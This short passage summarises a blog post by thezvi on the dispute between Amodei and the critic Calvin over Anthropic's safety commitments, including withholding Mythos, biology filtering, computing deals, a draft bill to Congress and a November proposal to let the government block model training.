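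In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei answered Calvin's criticism with a list of things Anthropic had done at some cost. The list includes withholding Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Thezvi agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

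Calvin's own list includes Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its dropped promise to pause, and a draft bill it shared with Congress. The computing deals show ambition, but they don't show that the warnings are false. The bill is more awkward for Anthropic because, according to Calvin, it would have overridden much of the states' AI law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Thezvi found the bill stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing.

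Amodei's November proposal is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would let the government block training as well as sales. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on sale that month, so it would probably be among the first companies the government could stop.
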